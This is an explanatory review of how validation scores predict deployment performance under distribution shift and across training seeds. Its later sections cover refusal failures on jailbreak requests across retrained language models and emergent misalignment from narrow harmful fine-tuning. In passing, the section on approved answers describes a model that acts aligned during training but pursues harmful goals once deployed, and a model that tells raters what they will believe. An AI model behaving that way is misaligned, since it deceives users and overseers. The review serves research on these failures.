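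Another explanation, by Mania and Sra, is based on how models' errors overlap. As Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) summarise it in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, accuracies before and after the shift should fall on a line if individual inputs are about as common after the shift as before, and if a model rarely gets right an input that a more accurate model gets wrong. The second condition helps because, in the extreme case where the better model is right wherever the worse one is, it cannot fall behind however much the shift changes the frequency of each input, as long as the labels stay the same. Two reruns with equal accuracy can meet this extreme condition only if they err on exactly the same inputs. Jordan found that such reruns make nearly independent errors, which is a reason to expect validation to be less predictive when the candidates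 differ only in their seeds.

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' experiments was Camelyon17, a benchmark of tumour images from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The variation remained when they averaged each type of model over ten runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Strong data augmentation, which trains models on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

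### ObjectNet and the range of scores

Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to have higher ObjectNet accuracy, but the relationship is weak across reruns of ResNet-50. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research that found a linear trend on ObjectNet across many ImageNet models. D'Amour and colleagues' averages also rise together, with ImageNet accuracy increasing from 75.9% for ResNet-50 to 86.2% for BiT, and ObjectNet accuracy from 25.9% to 52.0%. Across their 50 reruns of ResNet-50, however, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.22.

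Both findings can be true, because a correlation depends on how widely the scores vary as well as on how closely models follow the line. Suppose deployment accuracy rises by b points for each point of validation accuracy, and models deviate from that line with a standard deviation of τ points. If the validation scores have a standard deviation of σ, the correlation is

bσ / √(b²σ² + τ²).

Suppose performance after the shift follows a line in validation score with slope b = 2, and the scatter around the line has standard deviation τ = 1. For a varied collection of models whose validation scores have standard deviation σ = 5, the correlation between validation score and performance after the shift is 0.995. For reruns of one pipeline with σ = 0.1, it is 0.20, even though the line and the scatter around it are the same. The correlation is lower because the validation scores vary less, an effect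 statisticians call restriction of range.

Sampling noise weakens the correlation further. The 50 networks' ImageNet accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.11 points, whereas independent errors on 50,000 test images could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.19. Luck with particular images could therefore account for all the differences in validation score, in which case the top scorer's lead would not carry over to ObjectNet. With only 50 networks, the correlation of 0.22 is also imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.47.

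ImageNet validation accuracy was thus a good reason to choose BiT over ResNet-50 for ObjectNet, but almost no reason to choose one ResNet-50 over another. The first comparison covers only one pair of models, and BiT also had the benefit of pretraining, so it doesn't show that other changes that raise ImageNet accuracy by ten points would improve ObjectNet accuracy as much as BiT did.

The same effect makes a high R² less reassuring. Miller and colleagues' collections include weak models as well as strong ones, and this wide range raises R². A developer usually chooses among strong candidates with similar scores, so she needs to know how much deployment accuracy varies between models with the same score. If it varies little, any of the candidates will do, even if the correlation is low. On Camelyon17, models with the same score could be 45 points apart in deployment accuracy, so choosing at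 random among the top scorers would be very risky.

Researchers can also create the restriction themselves by tuning every model for the highest validation score. Teney and colleagues criticise studies that do this and then report how validation and shifted accuracy are related. In one such study, all methods scored between 98% and 99% before the shift, and the researchers found no correlation, positive or negative. They had little chance of finding one because they had kept only what Teney and colleagues call "a thin vertical slice" of the possible models.

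### When a better score means worse deployment

Teney and colleagues looked for models outside that slice. For Camelyon17, they took ten networks that the benchmark's creators had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 classifiers. In nearly every group of classifiers that shared a starting network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the training hospitals rose.

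The validation scores in these groups covered only a narrow range, so the trend was hard to see. The researchers therefore trained another 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that made them rely on different features. The falling trend was now obvious, but it began only past a certain point. Performance at the new hospital first rose with validation scores at the training hospitals, then fell as those scores increased further.

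A simple model of the mole photographs shows how both trends can occur in one collection. Suppose a network correctly diagnoses a share s of the photographs from the mole itself. For the rest, it uses the ink in a share r of cases and otherwise guesses. Among these harder photographs, ink matches the diagnosis 90% of the time in training but only 10% in deployment.

| Diagnosed from the mole (s) | Follows ink in the rest (r) | Validation accuracy | Deployment accuracy |
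|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 88% | 72% |
| 80% | 50% | 94% | 86% |
| 80% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 100% | 98% | 82% |

Validation scores and scores after the shift rise together across models that differ only in how well they read moles (the first two rows), but one rises as the other falls across models that differ only in how much they use ink (the last three). The same shift can therefore produce a positive or a negative correlation, depending on how the candidates differ. A developer who improves a network's general skill can expect both scores to rise, but training the same network longer may only make it rely more on ink.

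Teney and colleagues call the falling pattern "misspecification", a form of structural failure. They also prove, for linear regression, that adding a feature whose relation to the label changes enough can reduce the error before the shift and increase it afterwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) studies noisy data, which can also harm generalisation under a shift.

The falling pattern also appears outside Camelyon17. On five more datasets, Teney and colleagues used ordinary training methods without the penalty, ran each with ten seeds and recorded accuracy after every pass through the data. They found inverse correlations, to varying extents, on four of the five. On Waterbirds and on a dataset that changes over time, stopping training at the best validation score would have missed the versions that did best after the shift.

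The trends also depended on how they grouped the models. When they plotted only the ordinary Camelyon17 classifiers trained for ten passes, with all the starting networks together, the falling trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar accuracy before the shift and varied accuracy after it. An earlier large study had seen this vertical line and reported no trade-offs, but differences between starting networks can hide the trends within each one.

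These results don't show how common inverse correlations are in practice, and Teney and colleagues say the frequency is difficult to estimate. The penalty they used for Camelyon17 produces models that few developers would train, although models from ordinary training show the same tendency. Their informal view is that rising lines occur under mild shifts, and that larger shifts are more likely to produce vertical or falling patterns because they make more features misleading. If so, a benchmark with a rising line may contain no shortcut that fails after the shift, and validation's success on that benchmark would be poor evidence that it can detect such a shortcut.

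### Three ways to select a model

Developers use validation mostly to select a learning rate, a stopping point or a training method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much the selection rule affects the result. It introduced DomainBed, a common testing framework for methods that learn from several environments and aim to work in a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and seven other methods on seven image datasets, hiding one environment at a time and trying 20 randomly chosen settings for each method. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

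Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules. The first pools held-out images from all the training environments and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the new environment resembles the old ones. The second, leave-one-out validation, holds out each training environment in turn, trains on the rest, tests on the one held out and averages the results. It assumes that the training and deployment environments are all drawn from one larger population of environments. They call the third rule an oracle. It selects on labelled images from the hidden environment itself, which a developer without deployment labels can't do. They include it only to show what better selection could achieve.

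| Selection rule | Ordinary training | Best other method | Ordinary training, without ColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-out validation | 63.8% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 70.7% |

No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point under any rule. Ordinary training also exceeded the best published averages on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that other methods might gain from the same improvements. The result is stronger evidence that earlier baselines were weak than that invariance methods are useless.

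Ordinary validation did better than leave-one-out validation overall, but most of the difference comes from ColoredMNIST, the digit task in which colour is a shortcut. Without it, the gap for ordinary training shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. ColoredMNIST has only three environments. Leave-one-out validation holds out one for validation and another is hidden for testing, so each model trains on a single environment and a method such as IRM has nothing to compare. Leave-one-out validation may therefore have done poorly more because there were too few environments than because the method is flawed.

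ColoredMNIST also shows how the choice of settings can hide a useful method. With oracle selection, IRM averaged 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training 58.5%. With selection on held-out images from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. The settings that made IRM work were among the 20 candidates, but ordinary validation did not select them, presumably because a network that ignores colour scores worse where colour helps predict the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

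### Selection when every model scores well

Validation cannot distinguish between candidate models when they all score perfectly on it. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models to recognise familiar attributes in new combinations. For example, a model that has seen yellow apples and green bananas should recognise a green apple. They controlled the difficulty by varying how many attributes a test object could share with the closest training object.

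Almost every model reached perfect accuracy when the test objects had familiar combinations of attributes. Accuracy on new combinations was generally lower, and usually fell further as the test objects shared fewer attributes with the training objects. When the attribute values themselves were new, no model generalised properly. Models with equal validation scores therefore differed widely in what they could do.

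Camposampiero and colleagues selected models on a held-out 10% of the training data. Selection rules designed for new combinations did no better in their tests. This result only weakly supports ordinary validation, since a rule can only choose among the models that training has produced. Changing the models helped more. The researchers' networks, which had a built-in bias towards treating attributes separately, improved accuracy by 23.43% over standard designs with only 16% more parameters.

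### Selection in medical imaging

How much performance a developer loses by choosing a model on its validation score depends on which models are being compared. Kutlusan and Li (2026) show this in *Medical Image Segmentation*, where they trained models to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted outline matches the specialist's exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. They compared DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images and then adapted to the task, with two networks trained from scratch, a plain U-Net and a residual U-Net, which has extra internal connections. The table gives the three networks' Dice scores for breast ultrasound.

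| Model | Validation | First outside institution | Second outside institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual U-Net | 0.824 | 0.646 | 0.598 |
| Plain U-Net | 0.818 | 0.655 | 0.632 |
| Adapted DINOv2 | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.705 |

The order reverses completely. A developer who chose the residual U-Net for its validation score would lose 0.107 at the second institution. The validation ranking is uncertain, because the validation set had only 54 images and each model had a single run. DINOv2's advantage on outside data is better supported, because it beat both U-Nets on all eight outside test sets across the three kinds of image. Miller and colleagues likewise found that pretraining sometimes, but not always, moved models to a different line. Pretraining can supply information that the training data lack, and a validation set drawn from those data may not reflect the benefit.

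Choosing settings within one type of model was much less risky. Kutlusan and Li ran six searches over learning rates or the number of adjustable weights. In five of them, the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one test set. This count makes validation look worse than it was, because losing on a single test set counted as a failure. Many of the losses were also smaller than 0.013, the largest difference they saw between two runs with identical settings. They do not claim that selecting by validation measurably worsened test performance.

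In one search over four learning rates on polyp images, a rate of 0.001 scored best in validation. A rate of 0.003 scored 0.009 higher on one outside collection but 0.118 lower on another. The 0.001 rate had the highest average score across the three outside collections, 0.757 against 0.744 for the runner-up. All the images in one of those collections also appear in another, but leaving out the duplicated collection does not change the order of the top two rates.

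### Validating on held-out environments

A developer who expects to deploy at new hospitals can leave whole hospitals out of training and validate on them. This tests whether a model works at hospitals it wasn't trained on, which a random split of the photographs cannot do. But the held-out hospitals have to vary in the same ways as those where she will deploy. If ink accompanies melanoma at every hospital in her collection, a network that depends on ink will score well at all of them.

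The number of hospitals limits what validation can show, however many photographs each one supplies. Suppose a model fails at one hospital in ten. Three randomly chosen hospitals would include no failure 73% of the time, and twenty would include none 12% of the time. With 95% confidence, success at all three rules out only the possibility that the model fails at more than 63% of hospitals, while success at all twenty lowers that limit to 14%. Anyone who also uses these hospitals to choose among many models needs further hospitals for the final check.

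### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled deployment data show how the inputs have changed and how the models respond to them. Several methods estimate accuracy from this information, but each has to assume something about the missing labels.

The simplest idea is to measure how far the new inputs are from the training inputs. Kutlusan and Li did this using a standard statistical distance between the DINOv2 features of the two sets. The outside polyp collection farthest from the training data, at a distance of 0.200, had the highest Dice score, 0.867. Another was much closer, at 0.113, but scored only 0.740. The distance correctly showed that the images were different, but not whether the difference made polyps harder to outline.

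A second approach estimates accuracy by averaging the model's confidence in its answers. If a network gives its answers an average probability of 90%, and its probabilities are well calibrated, about 90% of the answers will be right. But a shift can spoil the calibration, as it did for some of D'Amour and colleagues' retinal networks on a new type of camera. The estimate will then be high for a network that confidently follows a shortcut, even if many of its answers are wrong.

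Disagreement between models is a third possible signal. Suppose two networks each have an error rate e on a yes-or-no task, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

d = 2e(1 − e).

An observed disagreement of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%, provided the networks are better than guessing. Now suppose that in deployment misleading ink causes both networks to misclassify the same 30% of photographs, while on the rest they still make independent errors 10% of the time. Disagreement falls to 12.6%, and the formula gives an error rate of 6.8%, but the true rate is 37%. The estimate falls because mistakes that both networks make don't show up as disagreement.

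A developer can check any of these methods on past shifts for which she has labels. A method that worked on several of them may well work on a similar one, but the evidence for that comes from the earlier labels. Without such a record, rising disagreement or unusual inputs are good reasons to investigate a model before releasing it, but the absence of these signs does not justify skipping the investigation.

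### Choosing which deployment inputs to label

Labelling a small sample of deployment data is often the simplest way to improve validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label some cartoons. *Predicting is not Understanding* showed that, for Camelyon17, labels for 1% of the new hospitals' images were enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

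A developer choosing between two models needs fewer labels if she labels only the inputs on which they disagree. Suppose two models for a yes-or-no task disagree on 10% of deployment inputs, and the better one is right in 60% of those cases. Its accuracy is then 2 percentage points higher. To detect this difference at two standard errors, she would need about 1,000 labels on randomly chosen inputs, but only about 100 on inputs where the models disagree.

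With many candidates, she can use the majority answer as a provisional label for each photograph and pay for real labels only where the leading models disagree. The provisional labels are a useful starting point if most candidates are right for independent reasons. If ten of the twelve rely on ink, the provisional labels will at first wrongly favour those ten, and she will need real labels on the disputed photographs to correct the error.

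Labels on inputs where two models disagree show which model is better but not whether either is good enough, because both may be wrong on the inputs where they agree. To find out, the developer also needs labels on randomly chosen inputs. With 300 of these, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the error rate of a model she has already chosen is at most about 7 percentage points above the rate she measures.

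## Variation between training runs of language models

Average scores on large benchmarks often change little between training runs of a language model, but predictions of rare words, answers to individual questions and refusals of particular harmful requests can change a good deal. Language models learn from far more data than the image and medical models that D'Amour and colleagues retrained, which might reduce the effect of the random seed. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, and two models that learned the true probability of every continuation would make identical predictions.

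### Convergence across seeds

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how similar models become when only the seed differs. It used the *PolyPythias* collection (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed set both the initial weights and the order of the data.

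For a given stretch of text, let p(s) and q(s) be the probabilities that two models give to the next token s. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the models by their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) ln( p(s) / q(s) ),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If one model gives two words 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. Convergence is minus the average divergence over pairs of seeds and over contexts, so it rises as the models become more alike. Fehlauer and colleagues estimated it from five seeds per size on 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and found four phases.

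| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Hardly changes | Give every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Match how common each token is, mostly ignoring context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Begin to use context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Make better use of earlier text |

In the last phase, training runs of larger models became similar again faster than runs of smaller ones. Runs of the smallest models barely became more similar, and ended about as far apart as they began.

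All the models' predictions improved throughout, even while they became less similar to each other. Suppose two models both give the right next word a probability of 5% in football reports and in legal documents. One then learns to give it 30% in football reports, and the other learns to do so in legal documents. Both have improved by the same amount, so a developer who watched only the average loss would not notice that their predictions now differ.

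The late convergence was also uneven. Models agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On infrequent tokens they ended up less alike than they had been before training. Rare tokens contribute little to the average loss, so a good validation score is weak evidence of how a model handles them. All the text was English, and models with far more than 410 million parameters may agree better on rare words.

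### Stable scores and unstable answers

Van der Wal and colleagues also found that, for each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was mostly consistent across the ten seeds, but the models often chose different answers to individual questions. They measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled near 0.5. If models use four answer options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that they choose the same answer on 62.5% of questions. These models are small and often wrong, so some of the disagreement is probably between guesses.

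Two of the 50 runs had clearly unusual accuracy. Both were among the largest models and had spikes in training loss, a warning sign that a developer could have seen without a stress test. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large variation in measures of gender bias, but they suspect it came from small or poorly written benchmarks rather than from real differences between the models.

Grammar depends much less on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* constructed 96 artificial languages to study how models learn nouns made from verbs, such as "destruction". It trained three models of 124 million parameters on each language, changing only the seed, and tested them on 34 points of grammar. Each test had 100 pairs of sentences, and a model passed a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

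The researchers converted accuracy to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the gap between the best and worst seed. The median gap was 0.020, the mean was 0.061, and 90% of gaps were at most 0.160. Where accuracy was above chance, these equal differences of about 1, 3 and 8 percentage points. The gaps tended to be larger where the models had learned the grammar less well. On one grammar point, where mean accuracy was 75.2%, the mean gap was 0.177, or about 9 percentage points. With 100 pairs per test, independent errors alone could produce an average gap of up to about 7 percentage points between the best and worst of three models, so even this gap may be largely due to chance.

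The gaps were also larger when these nouns acted as possessors, as in "the destruction's effect". Only 0.24% of the nouns in the training data appeared in that role. As with Fehlauer and colleagues' rare tokens, the results seem to depend more on the seed when training examples are scarce.

### Larger models

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these pretraining comparisons, with ten models of seven billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The table compares the standard deviation of their final scores with the largest standard deviation that independent errors would produce, calculated with the same formula as for the image classifiers.

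| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Limit for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |

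On the first four benchmarks, chance differences on individual questions could account for all the variation. MMLU is the exception, but these models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They had to answer with a letter, and a seed that happened to bias a model towards one letter would change many answers at once. When Madaan and colleagues scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, the average rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation fell to 0.12. The seed therefore had little effect on the models' overall knowledge. But models with the same average score can still give different answers, as the smaller models did.

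Results from other studies are more mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the order of the data stayed fixed, though HellaSwag scores and perplexity were relatively stable. Two more studies examined "pre-pretraining", a short period of training on artificial symbol sequences before training on ordinary text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a three-billion-parameter model without pre-pretraining averaged between 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks. Pre-pretraining added 1.7 to 1.9 points for every seed, but its effect on grammar scores ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which covered several languages, found unexpectedly high variation between three runs with identical set-ups.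 A developer who ran each version once could conclude either that pre-pretraining helps or that it doesn't, depending on the run.

### Refusals in 150 safety-trained models

Knowledge benchmarks don't test refusals, which most models learn only in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether retrained models fail to refuse the same harmful requests. It started from 75 one-billion-parameter models released with *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how to choose pretraining data from small experiments. The models covered 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of source texts, filtering and mixing, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. Chang and colleagues gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which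 made 150 models.

They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 harmful requests, and a classifier judged which responses were refusals. They then calculated each model's failure rate on every request and correlated these rates between pairs of models. Because 20 responses give a rough estimate of a failure rate, even identical models' estimated rates would not correlate perfectly. They corrected for this by dividing each correlation by √(ρₐρ_b), where ρₐ and ρ_b measure how consistent each model's estimated rates are across different sets of responses. If both are 0.9, for example, an observed correlation of 0.72 becomes 0.80.

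The last column of the table covers the requests that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, and gives the share of them that the other model also failed to refuse at least that often.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Shared near-certain failures |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

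A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. Even unrelated models correlate fairly strongly, because some requests are easier to refuse than others for every model.

Repeating a training run with the same seed doesn't reproduce the same model. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same initial weights and data order. After safety training, models from these repeats and the original correlated at 0.844. That is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe than to the 0.985 for copies of one run. Graphics processors don't carry out every calculation identically each time, and over a long training run these tiny differences are apparently enough to produce a different model.

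The data recipe matters more for how often a model fails than for which requests it fails on. It accounted for 49% of the variation between models in average failure rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety training. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe's share.

The classifier is the weakest part of the measurement. It missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 52.8%, while an audit suggested about 27.8%. If it made the same mistakes on similar responses from two copies of a run, it could exaggerate how alike the copies were. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four of the models by hand, without knowing which model had produced each one. With their labels, the correlation between copies of one run was 0.156 higher than between different runs, compared with 0.203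 higher with the classifier's labels. The 95% interval for the hand-labelled difference was 0.036 to 0.294, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. Replacing the safety data with another public collection barely changed the result for the one recipe they tested.

### Fine-tuning seeds

The correlation of 0.984 applies to a narrow change, reordering the same safety examples. Fine-tuning on other data can change a model's safety more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models several times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model received a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed, although randomness in generating the answers may have contributed to the difference. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, so one run was enough to show that fine-tuning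 made the model less safe, but not enough to show by how much.

Pretraining can also leave differences that appear only later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares branches of one pretraining run that differ in roughly the last 1% of their training text. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the branches refused alike after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, but differently after identical further training. Testing refusals only after fine-tuning would not have revealed this difference.

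Whether the pretraining seed or the fine-tuning seed matters more depends on the behaviour. BERT's gender correlations varied with the pretraining seed, but according to earlier work that Chang and colleagues cite, its answers on ordinary tasks varied more with the fine-tuning seed. They also report that the cognitive biases studied in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) depend more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern in how much attention models give each token. Average agreement was 0.968 between pretrained models and their instruction-trained versions, but 0.821 between models pretrained with different seeds. The two comparisons used texts of different lengths, so the exact size of the gap means little.

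The largest models in these comparisons have nine billion parameters. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical events, compares two runs with different seeds for each of two preference-training methods. Both runs of one method scored 57.2% overall, while the two runs of the other scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the 200 questions that involved four events. With so few questions, independent errors would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so some variation of this kind may be luck with particular questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), however, variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report.

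### What one checkpoint can show

A developer who releases the exact saved model (checkpoint) she tested doesn't need her results to hold for other training runs, unless she later retrains the model or treats it as representative of its training data.

If a developer only repeats the safety training with the examples in a new order, her list of requests that the model fails to refuse should remain a good guide. The list becomes less reliable if she repeats the pretraining, even on the same data. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of requests on which one model failed most often and tried them on other models. Models from the same pretraining run failed at 99.4% of the original's rate, but models from another run on the same data failed about 7% less often. A developer who retested only her old model's worst cases would therefore see an apparent improvement even if the new model were no safer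 overall, so she would need to test it on the full range of requests again.

One model is also a poor basis for comparing data recipes. Chang and colleagues found that comparing one model from each of two recipes reversed the ranking given by all six models per recipe in 23.4% of cases. When one model's average failure rate was used to estimate its recipe's, the standard error was 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the differences between recipes. Testing three pretraining runs reduced this to 1.99 points. Repeating only the safety training takes less compute but helps less. If the pretraining run and the order of safety training contribute to this error in the same 32-to-19 ratio as before, safety-training three copies of one pretraining run would reduce it only to about 3.0 points, and no number of copies could bring it below 2.7.

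None of the 150 models had more than one billion parameters. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues also tested smaller models. The correlation between copies of a run exceeded the correlation between different runs by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger models converge faster gives some reason to expect a smaller gap in much larger models, but that finding is about predicting ordinary text, which is a different behaviour from refusing harmful requests. Checking this with 75 pretraining runs of seven-billion-parameter models would take more than a million hours on one graphics processor, since each of Madaan and colleagues' runs of that size took about 15,000 hours, according to Chang and colleagues.

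## Specifying intended behaviour in language models and testing whether it holds

In post-training, a language model learns from examples of good answers and from ratings of its own answers. Several dispositions can produce the same approved answers, so a model may pass every check on familiar requests and still behave badly on others. Developers have tried to rule out unwanted dispositions with more varied training situations and with written descriptions of the behaviour they want. They have also begun to predict how often a model will misbehave after release and to compare those predictions with the observed rates.

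### What approved answers leave open

Suppose raters score answers to questions in subjects they know well. One model gives the answer it has learned is true, and another gives the answer the raters will believe. If the raters are never wrong, both models get the same score on training and held-out questions. Their answers differ in deployment whenever users hold mistaken beliefs. If the raters are mistaken on 2% of the questions, the second model scores 2 percentage points higher, so the underspecification becomes a structural failure.

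*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the choice between such dispositions as a matter of inductive bias. The biases it lists include the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the training data and the way the developer splits text into tokens. In the worst case, a model behaves exactly like an aligned one (one that does what its developers intend) during training, then pursues harmful goals once in use. AISI's open questions include which design choices favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and how much the outcome depends on the random initial weights.

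### Emergent misalignment

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow area can make it misaligned in many others. Experts surveyed before the first results came out had not expected this.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". They discovered this effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The training examples fit at least two rules, "give harmful answers to coding requests" and "give harmful answers". Held-out coding requests can't distinguish these rules, because a model that follows either one will write insecure code.

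The size of the effect is hard to measure. The original test had only eight questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that results depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Such tests can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. The study tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

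Superficial features of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in response length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

One explanation is that training reaches the broad rule more easily than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues that supports this with measures of how efficient and stable each solution is. To look for a narrower solution, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice several times, changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one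 had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions than the other. Such a pair would suggest that a model could learn the financial advice equally well without the harm spreading to other topics.

The largest difference of this kind shrank as they tested the models on more questions, so most of it was probably noise. In most of their experiments, lower training loss was associated with more misalignment elsewhere. These runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that are all broadly misaligned. Agreement between runs is weak evidence here, as in the linear example. Changing the learning rate is also only one way to look for a narrower solution.

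Li and colleagues asked whether they could predict how the harm spreads. They collected 822 real user requests that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's activations for each request and measured their distance from the average activations for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.

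Requests closer to the fine-tuning data produced more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a request's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of individual answers, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 requests and reported the network layer with the best correlation. For three of the four datasets (all but insecure code), open-ended requests also tended to be closer to the fine-tuning data, which could explain part of the effect.

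They then changed the format of the training data without changing its content. For example, they turned harmful medical advice into computer functions that return the same advice. Training on the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. A developer who tested the model only on requests very different from the fine-tuning data could therefore miss most of the harm.

The experiments also weaken the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona. When Li and colleagues instead prompted models to act as an evil persona, harmfulness did not fall with distance. This is evidence against a complete switch of character, though a persona that appears more strongly on some requests than on others could still produce the observed pattern. Li and colleagues also found no single internal direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions for medical and financial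 advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

Some of the change may come from forgetting earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions and still found some broad misalignment, though less than with the lowest-rated answers. Harmful examples therefore can't be the whole explanation.

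### When training favours a less accurate solution

In the cases so far, the data fit both the intended and the unintended behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that training can go wrong even if the intended behaviour fits the data best. Their argument starts from Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, the probability of a region U of weights is proportional to

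Z(U) = ∫ exp(−nℓ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over U, ℓ(w) is the average loss on the examples, and φ(w) is the probability of the weights w before any data. A region can therefore be probable because its best weights fit very well or because it contains many weights that fit almost as well.

Let U surround a simple but misaligned solution and V a complex but aligned one with a lower loss. For large n, a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models such as neural networks, gives approximately

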